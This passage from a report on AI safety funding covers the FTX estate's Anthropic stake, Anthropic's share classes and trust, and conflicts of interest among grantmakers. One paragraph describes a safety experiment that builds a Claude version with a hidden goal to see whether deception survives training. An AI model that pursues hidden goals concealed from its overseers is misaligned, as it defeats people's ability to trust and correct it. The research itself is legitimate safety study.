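The estate first tried to sell its stake in 2023, but the attempt failed after months of due diligence by potential buyers. In February 2024 it asked the bankruptcy court for permission to sell by auction or in private deals. The Block reported, citing the motion, that the estate held 7.84 percent of Anthropic and had redacted the price it wanted to avoid discouraging higher offers. Its lawyers wanted to profit from excitement about AI and sell before Anthropic diluted the stake further. A group of FTX customers objected. Judge John Dorsey approved the sale after the two sides reached a compromise, according to ABI.

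The buyers had to accept unusual terms. Under Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), dated 22 March, they took the shares "as is" and acknowledged that the seller might know things about Anthropic that it had not told them. They also took on FTX's obligations and restrictions as a shareholder. CoinDesk, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds but not money from the United Arab Emirates. The eventual buyers included the trading firm Jane Street, the venture fund G Squared and funds linked to Abu Dhabi.

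The FTX estate received $884 million for about 29.5 million shares in the first sale. It sold the remaining 15 million that spring for $30 each, or just over $452 million, according to court filings cited in crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. The two sales brought in $1.336 billion for about 44.5 million shares, 2.67 times the $500 million FTX had paid roughly two and a half years earlier, for a profit of $836 million.

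The estate used this money to help repay FTX's creditors, and none of it went to charity. The creditors were due between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion under the repayment plan of October 2024, and the Anthropic shares covered 8 or 9 percent of that.

### What the shares would have been worth in 2026

Anthropic set the price of its initial public offering (IPO) on 18 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The $1.5 trillion valuation is fully diluted, meaning it includes stock options and other rights to future shares. Excluding those rights, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion.

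The simplest way to value FTX's old stake is to count shares. By September 2026 Anthropic had split each share into ten, so the 44.54 million shares the estate sold had become 445.4 million, according to iProUP's *FTX vendió su participación en Anthropic para pagar deudas* (2026). The table uses post-split shares.

| Moment | Price per share | Value of 445.4M shares | Multiple of purchase price |
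|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, October 2021 | $1.12 | $0.50B | 1 |
| Estate's sales, 2024 | $3.00 | $1.34B | 2.7 |
| IPO price, 18 November 2026 | $83.00 | $37.0B | 74 |
| First day's closing price | $97.17 | $43.3B | 87 |

If the estate had kept every share and bought no more, its stake would have been worth almost 28 times as much at the IPO price as the estate got for it. At $83 a share, a $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18.1 billion shares, so the stake would have shrunk from 7.84 percent in early 2024 to about 2.5 percent. Applying the old 7.84 percent to the new valuation would give $118 billion, more than three times what the stake would have been worth.

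A valuation based on a count of shares already allows for dilution. New shares reduce an existing shareholder's percentage but not the number of shares they own, and the price reflects any effect on their value. The Ukrainian finance site Мінфін, in *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026), nevertheless lists dilution among the things that a figure of $43.3 billion leaves out.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of the estate's reasons for selling. The 2024 sales, at $30 a share, implied that the whole company was worth about $17 billion. By the IPO, the company's value had risen 88-fold but its share price had risen only 28-fold, because of dilution. Investors lose from dilution when a company sells new shares too cheaply. Anthropic's later investors paid far more per share than FTX's buyers had, so the estate would have been much better off keeping its shares, even as its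 percentage of the company shrank.

Мінфін's other cautions are sound. Taxes and limits on selling might have reduced the proceeds. Selling the stake would probably have lowered the share price, because it would have been 45 percent as large as the whole public offering. Above all, the estate's managers had creditors waiting for cash. They could not have known in 2024 what the shares would sell for in 2026, and if Anthropic had failed, FTX's former customers would have borne the loss.

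Bankman-Fried sees the missed gain as support for his claim that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone, and he cited the Anthropic investment in an appeal to the Supreme Court in September 2026. The judge at his trial had compared him to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas and wins. In Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*, John Ray, who ran the estate, similarly replied that Bankman-Fried had gambled with his customers' money.

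### Who controls Anthropic

Neither FTX nor its creditors could control Anthropic, though some effective altruists wondered about both possibilities in November 2022. Amodei told Kantrowitz that Bankman-Fried had seemed a good fit because he expected much of AI and cared about safety, but that Amodei had seen enough red flags to give him non-voting shares and keep him off the board. The buyers in 2024 also got non-voting shares.

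The Series A investors had more say because they had a seat on the board. According to Vox, that seat was held in 2023 by Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the venture capitalist Yasmin Razavi, so an employee of the field's largest grantmaker, which also had family ties to Anthropic's leadership, had one vote in four. Once Anthropic had raised enough money and enough time had passed, the right to fill the seat was to pass to a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

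Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated mission, which is to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The law doesn't specify who chooses the directors, and ordinary shareholders might choose people who care mainly about profit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the company addressed this with a special class of shares, Class T, which lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic created these shares when it closed its Series C round in 2023. They pay no dividends, and the trustees can't sell them.

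Anthropic's board and some other stakeholders picked the first five trustees, who were then to choose their own successors. Trustees receive modest pay and no shares. Three of the original five came from organisations already discussed: Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, and Zach Robinson was running Effective Ventures. Vox remarked that the list drew disproportionately on effective altruism. The effective altruists who had invested in Anthropic were due to lose their board seat, but trustees from the same circles would help choose most of the board.

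By the time Anthropic filed for its IPO, it had added a second layer of control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, with legal exceptions | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
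| F | Company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' company, Founder LLC, owns a single Class F share. It always carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, which covers shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that each founder still at the company has one vote on how to vote the share, and a majority decides. While all seven remain, any four can outvote every other shareholder combined. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, including some options and similar rights. Together the founders hold about 1.7 billion, or roughly 9 percent of the company. FTX's old stake would have been nearly twice as large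 as Amodei's, but it would have carried no votes under the terms FTX had accepted.

The Trust has the stronger formal power over the board. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust cannot dismiss Amodei itself but could replace most of the directors, who normally hire and dismiss the chief executive. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that employee has pledged to charity. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and that the Trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

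Some of the appointments support his view. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Neither is known for technical work on AI safety. But the trustees are meant to include AI safety experts, and outsiders could not distinguish a trust that had never used its powers from one whose directors did what the trustees wanted.

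Even as shareholders, the early donors could do little to steer Anthropic by 2026. Its structure shields it equally from investors who want quick profits and those who want more caution. A donor who thought the company was moving too fast could sell their shares or try to persuade the founders and trustees.

### The argument over funding a frontier company

One objection to these investments is that they funded another competitor in an industry where, as Coefficient Giving argued, competition already pushes companies to neglect safety. The objection holds only if Anthropic needed the investors' money, went on to compete at the frontier, and by its presence led other companies to move faster.

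Anthropic depended on early investors for about half of what it had raised by mid-2023. By then, however, Google had invested some $400 million and Anthropic had closed a further round of $450 million. Commercial investors were clearly interested within about a year of the Series B, so the early money probably brought the company's growth forward by a year or two and may not have decided whether it existed. This was less obvious in 2021, when Anthropic had no product and a staff of 15 to 20.

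Nobody now disputes that Anthropic competes at the frontier. Schmidt recalls that Amodei promised him a very small company, and says it is now a large and normal one. In 2023 Anthropic was seeking up to $5 billion for models that it told investors could begin to automate large parts of the economy. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026) reports that by its IPO the company had committed roughly $900 billion to chips, data centres and other infrastructure over the coming decades. Mowshowitz finds the clearest sign of a race in the prospectus, where Anthropic makes using AI to build better AI its central plan and warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

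The effect on other companies is much harder to establish. Elon Musk backed OpenAI because he feared that Google would dominate AI, so the rivalry was several years old when Anthropic appeared. OpenAI also set off the public rush with ChatGPT, in Anthropic's second year, while Anthropic chose to sell mainly to businesses. A third strong company could still have added to the pressure. On the day Anthropic priced its shares, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, doubted that either company fully understood the other's safety practices and warned that the race could encourage excessive risks. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival and has his own reasons to criticise it, but the mechanism he describes is plausible, because a company that can't see how careful its competitor is may assume the worst and cut its own tests short.

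Anthropic's defenders reply that safety researchers need frontier models to work on. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Vox that the field was "very, very bottlenecked" by the lack of experiments on such models. In one experiment that Vox observed in 2023, Evan Hubinger wanted to build a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, with the open goal of being helpful and the hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then apply the standard training method, which rewards the model for answers that people judge to be good, and see whether the hidden goal survived. Kaplan warned him not to assume that it would. Hubinger noted that if the deception disappeared, the reason might be that he had not tried hard enough to produce it.

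Ordinary customers could not have run this experiment, because they can't retrain Claude at will. The example supports Kaplan's claim that researchers need deep access to a powerful model. It gives less support to the claim that they must also own the company and sell the model. A government, or a donor with enough money, could in principle have bought such access from OpenAI or Google. But the founders had tried working inside someone else's company and left because they could not control what it did with the results.

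Some of the benefits reach other companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei shares Anthropic's safety research as a public good. This includes work on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. But the founders planned from the start to keep the core technical details of their models private.

Amodei's other argument is about norms. He wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, and points out that Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, a set of promises to add safeguards as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. This is some evidence that an example from inside the industry can spread, but governments were pressing for such policies at about the same time, so Anthropic can't claim all the credit.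 Not everyone in the industry trusts Anthropic's motives. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, accused Amodei of believing that only Anthropic should build AI, which Amodei called an outrageous lie. Nvidia had a commercial interest in the quarrel, since Amodei wanted limits on the sale of its chips to China.

A harder test is whether Anthropic will set an example when doing so loses it customers. It warns shareholders that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, though, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it on its own initiative but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry also slows down. That position is reasonable if less careful companies would overtake one that slowed down alone. It also means that in 2026 the company donors had backed for its caution believed it had to keep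 pace with its competitors.

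## Conflicts of interest between donors, grantmakers and recipients

Moskovitz and Tallinn owned shares in Anthropic while they funded research on the dangers of AI. If that research led governments to restrict AI companies, the shares could lose value. This is a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or personal interest that could bias a decision someone is trusted to make.

Conflicts can also arise from personal relationships, or when one person has a role on both sides of a grant. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, lived with two OpenAI researchers when his organization decided to fund OpenAI in 2017. In 2022 Nick Beckstead ran the Future Fund and was also a trustee of Effective Ventures, which received FTX money.

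A grantmaker can have a conflict of interest without acting on it. If his sister runs a laboratory that applies for $1 million, the conflict exists as soon as the application arrives, even if he then votes against it. To show that he favoured his sister, an outsider would need evidence that someone without the tie would have refused the grant or made it smaller. Funders rarely have two separate teams judge the same application, so this evidence hardly ever exists. A conflict can also bias a grantmaker against an applicant, if he turns down a good project for fear of looking partial.

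### The OpenAI grant of 2017

According to *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in three yearly instalments of $10 million. The grant had an unusual condition that Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Good Ventures lists the same amount and condition. Each instalment was larger than Farquhar's estimate of all spending on AI safety in 2016, although most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing AI rather than making it safe.

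Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from its partnership with OpenAI than from anything OpenAI did with the money. It wanted close ties with one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. It thought that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best, and that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It was also comfortable with the size of the grant because OpenAI had other large sources of money.

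When OpenAI launched, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought that developers might one day need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI's office about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

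OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this grant. Before deciding, Open Philanthropy's staff visited OpenAI's office and talked to OpenAI's leaders, other AI laboratories and safety groups, and their own technical advisers.

Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties near the end of its write-up. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

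The advisers' role matters more than the shared house. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely because of its technical advisers' views, and two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI. It did not say whether it had excluded them from discussions about this grant. They may have given the same advice as someone with no ties to OpenAI, and OpenAI did become as important as Open Philanthropy had expected. But an accurate forecast doesn't show that Open Philanthropy paid the right amount, or that the money had to go to OpenAI rather than DeepMind or a university.

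The board seat created a further conflict that would grow with time. Open Philanthropy's executive director held the seat, and as a director he owed loyalty to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy planned to review after three years whether its involvement was making OpenAI a better force for AI safety. By then he would have supplied much of that involvement, so he would be judging his own work unless other people carried out the review.

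Critics at the time focused on the grant's cost. One defence was that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend $30 million on AI and no other organisation could absorb that much. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, replied that he could not believe this without disbelieving Open Philanthropy's own account, which put the partnership ahead of the money. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalled a much friendlier deal, in which OpenAI's Sam Altman would have been happy to have Open Philanthropy join and did not treat the seat as something to sell. The commenter added that young organisations often give major backers a seat anyway, but conceded that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. That difficulty leaves outsiders with no good way to judge whether the $30 million achieved its main purpose, which was to give Open Philanthropy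 influence.

### Karnofsky and Anthropic

Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei later married. He left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year she co-founded Anthropic. If he had stayed, he would have been overseeing OpenAI while his wife helped run a competitor.

His departure ended the conflict at OpenAI, but he still had one at Open Philanthropy. Grants for AI policy can affect which rules Anthropic has to follow, and grants for safety research can train people it later hires. The tie was financial as well as personal. At the offer price in the stock market listing, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion.

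In January 2025, after leaving Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky joined Anthropic himself. The move ended the problem of a grantmaker with a family interest in an AI company. It also gives critics a reason to re-examine his earlier decisions, which could have helped the company he eventually joined. But he joined about eight years after the OpenAI grant and four years after Anthropic's founding, so the move is weak evidence of what he intended at either time. His marriage is also a poor guide to his opinion on any given question about Anthropic.

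The obvious safeguard was recusal, or stepping out of a decision, but outsiders can't tell from the grant pages which decisions he sat out. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains why. In August 2017, five months after publishing the OpenAI write-up, the organisation generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees. It also removed most of the old disclosures from its website, because it thought some had needlessly invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few where people had already discussed the relationship in public or where readers needed it to understand the case for the grant. Staff still had to declare relevant relationships internally before anyone approved a grant.

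Privacy is a much weaker reason for silence about the publicly known marriage between the head of the field's largest grantmaker and the president of a leading AI company than about a junior employee who has dated someone at a small charity, where it is a reasonable concern. Open Philanthropy could have published that its head had recused himself from a decision without adding anything about his private life.

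### Two roles at the Future Fund

Beckstead and his colleague William MacAskill helped distribute the Future Fund's money while also serving as trustees of one of its recipients, Effective Ventures, which housed CEA and 80,000 Hours.

A person who is both a charity's trustee and its grantmaker can't fully do both jobs, because a trustee should get good terms for the charity, while a grantmaker should turn it down if someone else would use the money better. The total that Effective Ventures later repaid does not show who approved each payment, or whether Beckstead or MacAskill recused himself from those decisions. Either man might also have had sound reasons, after years of working with CEA and 80,000 Hours, to think they would use the money well.

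The overlap weakened scrutiny of donors as well as safeguards against favouritism. A charity's trustees should ask where a large gift comes from and what would happen if the donor failed. Trustees who also work for the donor's foundation will find it hard to press these questions, because their colleagues there will hear them as doubts about the foundation and its staff. Better questions might have led the charity to spend the money more slowly, even if they had not exposed the fraud.

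When FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures had to decide how to deal with the bankrupt estate, and its interests could differ sharply from those of the former Future Fund staff. Beckstead and MacAskill recused themselves from the charity's decisions about FTX, but by then the money had arrived and the charity had made plans that depended on it.

### The critique of Redwood Research

Redwood Research, founded in 2021, got most of its early money from Open Philanthropy. In 2023 two researchers using the name Omega published a long critique of Redwood, and their concerns included its ties to Open Philanthropy. A reader's summary, *Critiques of Redwood Research*, lists a lack of senior machine learning staff as the first of their four main complaints.

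Two people wrote *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* without signing their names. They said that one of them had more than four years' experience in technical AI safety and the other was junior. They would have preferred to sign, but believed it would be "professionally unwise". They also warned readers not to assume that the two of them had nothing to gain.

Omega's caution is understandable, because criticising Redwood also meant criticising the judgement of its funders, who might well assess the critics' next application. But Omega's fear doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy would have punished anyone, and Open Philanthropy had funded some of its own critics.

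Anonymity also hides the critics' own conflicts of interest. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply on the EA Forum, argued that accused people should be able to face their accusers. It objected especially to the suggestion that an organisation should stop hiring and raising money until it has answered anonymous charges, which it said invited abuse. A rival that wanted Redwood's staff or grants could publish the same kind of attack.

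How much this matters depends on the claim. Readers could check Redwood's published papers and its staff's experience without knowing who had raised the subject, but the accounts of its working culture came from unnamed people, so readers had to rely mostly on the accusers' honesty. Omega told a commenter on *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* that the post had taken at least 50 hours. With more time, Omega said, the pair would have shown it to reviewers from outside Redwood, who would have caught some of the problems readers found.

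The two critics could have answered part of the objection while staying anonymous. Someone both sides trusted could have checked where the critics worked, who paid them and whether they competed with Redwood for grants, and published the answers. Nobody in the field had that job, so readers had to choose between taking Omega's word and ignoring the critique.

### What the written policies required

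Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy applied to all staff, with extra duties for grant investigators. Each investigator kept a list, updated at least once a year, of relatives, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors, people who supported them financially and other interests that might overlap with their grants. The legal team reviewed the list and decided with senior staff what each conflict required. For a mild conflict, the investigator might only have to tell the people who would approve the grant. For a stronger one, the investigator might have to withdraw, or the grant might need an independent reviewer.

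Staff also had to disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they couldn't politely refuse, and they could not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The trading ban mainly guards against people profiting from confidential information, since it doesn't remove a conflict from shares that someone already owns and may prolong it by preventing a sale.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* keeps most of this text. The legal team now "recommends" measures, whereas under the earlier policy it drew up a list of conflicts on which investigators were required to act. This may be only a change in wording, since investigators must still tell approvers about any required steps. A new passage generally discourages staff from joining the boards of nonprofits, especially those of grantees, and suggests that they attend as observers or send detailed feedback instead. In 2017 the same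 organisation made a $30 million grant mainly for a seat on a nonprofit's board.

Under the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 draft, *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, a fund member could not vote on an application from a close relative, a current partner or someone with whom they had ended a relationship less than a year before. A member who lived with the applicant could still vote, but the fund then had to publish the connection. Members had to disclose close friendships but not ordinary ones, and the draft suggested about four hours a month together as the threshold. They also had to disclose having worked with an applicant on something that took more than 50 hours or had at least $10,000 at stake.

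The draft supplemented CEA's unfinished rules on members' own organisations, which included any where the member had worked in the past year or sat on the board. A member could not propose a grant to such an organisation or take part in the decision, except to argue against the grant. A later working version of the fund's policy reversed the 2020 draft's balance between recusal and disclosure. Members who were close friends with an applicant or shared a home with one would normally step out of the decision, but nobody had to publish the conflict.

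The Survival and Flourishing Fund's public FAQ contains no rules on conflicts of interest. In at least one earlier round, though, recommenders declared their conflicts and the group voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not join the discussion or allocate money to the applicant.

| | Open Philanthropy | LTFF, 2020 draft | SFF practice |
|---|---|---|---|
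| Declared to | Legal team and approvers | Other fund members | Other recommenders |
| Who steps out | Decided case by case | Partners, recent partners, close relatives | Recommenders with a conflict, after a group vote |
| Published | No relationships by default | Housemates and older relationships, if the member votes | Grant amounts and the names of consenting recommenders |

The 2017 grant shows how much the rules differ. Under the LTFF draft, Karnofsky could probably have voted on it if the fund published his living arrangements. CEA's rules would have kept him out of any decision to renew it, because by then he was on OpenAI's board. Under Open Philanthropy's later policy, whether he could take part would have depended on its lawyers and senior colleagues, and the public would probably not have learned what they decided.

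### The defence that the field is small

Open Philanthropy accepted some of this risk. In its essay on "hits-based giving", or backing many long shots in the hope that a few succeed greatly, it wrote that it did not put "extremely high weight" on avoiding conflicts. The well-connected specialists it had hired were naturally friends with many of the best advisers and applicants. It admitted that this made it much more likely to lose objectivity, but thought that avoiding such situations too strictly would make it miss its best grants.

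The fund member who drafted the LTFF policy made the same case in more detail. Usually only one or two people at the fund knew enough to judge a given project, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The fund's members all worked part-time, and the whole group could spend at most an hour on each grant. If the experts recused themselves, a good project might be rejected because nobody else could explain its merits. A strict recusal rule would also punish researchers for working with grantmakers, and grantmakers for getting to know the field.

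Suppose a fund has five members, and each has a 40 percent chance of a friendship or closer tie with any given applicant. If the ties are independent, all five members will have one in only about 1 percent of cases (0.4⁵). But if only two members understand the research, a rule that excludes friends would leave the fund without an expert in 16 percent of cases (0.4²). If the rule excludes only partners and close relatives, and the chance of such a tie is 5 percent, this falls to 0.25 percent (0.05²). In practice the risk is higher under either rule, because experts in the same subject tend to know the same people.

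The defence is therefore a fairly good argument against a rule that excludes every friend, but not against one that excludes only spouses, relatives and board members, who are few even in a small field.

An expert who is recused from a grant decision can still share what she knows. The Hewlett Foundation is a large American foundation outside the movement, and its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) allows a director, adviser or employee to introduce an affiliated organisation. That person must disclose the tie, stay out of every discussion of the proposed grant and leave the meeting while it is discussed, except to answer specific requests for information. Critics of the LTFF draft proposed much the same arrangement and added that it would make the other members examine the grant more carefully. The drafter doubted that part-time colleagues would have time to draw out enough of an expert's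 reasoning.

That objection is credible for the LTFF's small grants. If an outside review costs $20,000, it would use up half of a $40,000 grant, but less than 0.1 percent of the $30 million that went to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had the most money at stake and employed full-time staff, so it had the weakest excuse for relying on advisers who worked for the applicant.

Publishing conflicts of interest is the other safeguard, and one commenter on the LTFF draft thought it mattered most where a fund collects money from the public. Moskovitz and Tuna can ask Open Philanthropy's staff about a conflict privately, much as the owners of a private company can question its managers. Small donors to the LTFF can't, so they need the fund to publish what it knows. Internal disclosure might therefore satisfy the couple, but it is less useful to an applicant who lost to a grantmaker's friend, or to a lawmaker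 who reads advice from a policy institute that the couple funded.

The SFF can exclude conflicted judges more easily, because other recommenders can still fund an applicant on their own. But some of its conflicts arise outside the group of recommenders. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, Oliver Habryka developed the process with Tallinn and the researcher Andrew Critch. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, later received money through it. The funders always make the final decision, so designing the process did not give him control over the result.

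In 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), created a new conflict of interest by asking organisations it had funded or worked with to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants. It wanted advice from groups active in the same areas, particularly on grants that might do harm. The SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) names four participants and mentions five more that did not agree to be identified. Three of the four, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, had been due a total of about $2 million in the SFF's 2024 round.

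These groups know the work well, but they may also compete with the applicants for staff, attention and Tallinn's money. The panel has no vote, although the company at first told recommenders that it could approve or veto grants, an error for which the company's chief executive took responsibility. Recommenders usually see how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but only the company's staff and the funders see who gave them. This confidentiality lets participants speak frankly about a dangerous project, but it also lets them damage a rival without having to answer for it. The company could keep the answers confidential and still require each participant to declare whether it competes with the applicant.

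Rules for staff and advisers also don't cover the donors' own investments. Even if Moskovitz left the decision on a grant that affects Anthropic entirely to Open Philanthropy's employees, they would still know that he had invested in the company and that his foundation paid for their work. He could deal with that conflict only by giving up the shares or any profit from them.

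## What the public could learn about who paid

In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. Tuna described the transfer to Forbes that November, but when Anthropic went public a year later, the couple still had not named the nonprofit. No rule required them to announce it. In the United States, disclosure requirements for rich donors depend mostly on the legal form of the organization that holds or passes on their money, which the donors can choose.

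### What each legal form reveals

A private foundation usually gets its money from one family or company. Anyone can read its tax return, which lists its grants, its assets and the names of its large donors. A public charity has a wider range of donors. It must name its largest donors to the tax authority, but it can remove the names from the public copy of its return and leave only the amounts.

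An advocacy nonprofit, called a 501(c)(4) after its section of the tax code, may lobby without limit and spend some of its money on elections. It can keep its donors' names private, and since 2020 it has not had to report them to the tax authority either. A super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising, must name its donors, but if a donor is an advocacy nonprofit, the public sees only the nonprofit's name.

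A donor to a donor-advised fund pays money into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. The sponsor's tax return lists the grants from all its accounts together, so readers can't tell which donor recommended which grant. *Wall Street’s Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities* (Simani, 2026) reports that sponsors held more than $327 billion in assets in 2024 and accounted for about a quarter of all individual giving in the United States.

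A limited liability company (LLC) can make grants, invest and pay for political work, and it does not publish a tax return. Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the IPO valuation, into a fund set up as an LLC. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price* (2026), Anthropic preferred an LLC to a tax-exempt charity because it allows more forms of giving, such as direct payments to groups of people. Anthropic has promised to publish details of the fund's structure and governance, but the fund will not have to file the list of grants that a foundation files.

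| Legal form | Example | What the public can see | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Good Ventures | Grants, assets, large donors | Names of some private investments |
| Public charity | Center for AI Safety | Income, spending, top salaries, size of large gifts | Donors' names |
| Advocacy nonprofit | Public First Action | Much the same as for a charity | Donors' names, even from the tax authority |
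| Super PAC | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Donors and spending | Who gave to a nonprofit donor |
| Donor-advised fund | Accounts used by Moskovitz and Tuna | The sponsor's total assets and grants | Who recommended a grant |
| LLC | Coefficient Giving | Basic registration details | Accounts and grants |
| Private company | Anthropic until November 2026 | Usually the sums raised, directors and executives | Most investors, accounts |
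| Listed company | Anthropic since November 2026 | Audited accounts, directors, top executives, holders of more than 5 percent | Most smaller shareholders |

Tax returns also come out late. A foundation whose financial year ends in December has until mid-May to file and can extend that to mid-November. If it made a grant in January 2025, the public might first see it in November 2026, 22 months later.

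### What funders publish by choice

Much of what outsiders know about AI safety funding comes from records that the funders could have kept private. Coefficient Giving is an LLC with several affiliated nonprofits, according to *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*, an AP report carried by The Independent in November 2025. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Most of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's giving flows through Good Ventures and donor-advised funds, according to *Change agents*, a Forbes India profile of the couple.

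Suppose Coefficient Giving's staff recommend $2 million for a policy institute, and the couple pay it from a donor-advised fund. The public copy of the institute's return shows a $2 million gift without a donor's name. The fund sponsor's return lists the institute among thousands of recipients, and the gift doesn't appear on Good Ventures' return. Only an entry in Coefficient Giving's public database would connect the gift with the people behind it, and Coefficient Giving can choose not to publish one.

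The database discloses much more than the law requires of an LLC, but it is incomplete, which makes it less useful for checking totals. Journalists' totals differ widely. The AP report of November 2025 put the couple's giving through Open Philanthropy at more than $4 billion, including over $580 million for AI safety. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* later gave $7 billion for the whole organisation, and AP's article on Anthropic's listing, which WFTV carried in November 2026, gave more than $8 billion since 2014. Coefficient Giving was on course to give away $2 billion in a year, which explains only part of the difference. Some totals may include other donors' money, or pledges as well as payments.

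Recipients can also name their donors voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute is a public charity, so it could have kept the donor of its $665 million cryptocurrency gift in 2021 out of its public return. But it has named him as Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Otherwise, public records might have shown only the amount of what was then the largest gift to an AI safety organisation.

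### Following one stake

Anthropic named Moskovitz as a Series A investor in May 2021 but did not say how many shares he had bought. For the next four and a half years, the public could not tell whether he kept them, sold some or bought more.

Tuna told Forbes that the couple had moved the stake into a "non-profit vehicle" in early 2025. She said they did so to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Forbes estimated the shares were worth $500 million in mid-November 2025 and reported that neither the couple nor their foundation owned a stake in OpenAI.

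Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* (2026) reports that Forbes later put the holding at up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic. A stake of that size would be worth $500 million at a company valuation of about $62 billion, roughly Anthropic's valuation in March 2025, around the time of the transfer. At the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, it would be worth $12 billion. The $12 billion figure is an upper limit based on Forbes's estimate rather than a filing.

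The people involved have described the shares' new owner differently. Moskovitz wrote that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him and Tuna no personal benefit. Alexander Berger wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving, which he runs. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple had transferred the shares to a nonprofit, which AP described as undisclosed.

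Moskovitz's wording suggests he meant Good Ventures, but then it is odd that the spokesperson did not name it. The couple could also have used a second foundation, or "our foundation" could be a loose description of a public charity or a donor-advised fund. Donors have a tax reason to consider the last two, because someone giving private-company shares that have risen in value can usually deduct their full market price if they go to a public charity, but only their original cost if they go to a private foundation. This doesn't show what the couple did, but the type of recipient matters to anyone trying to find the shares, because a foundation's return names its large donors and a charity's public return does not.

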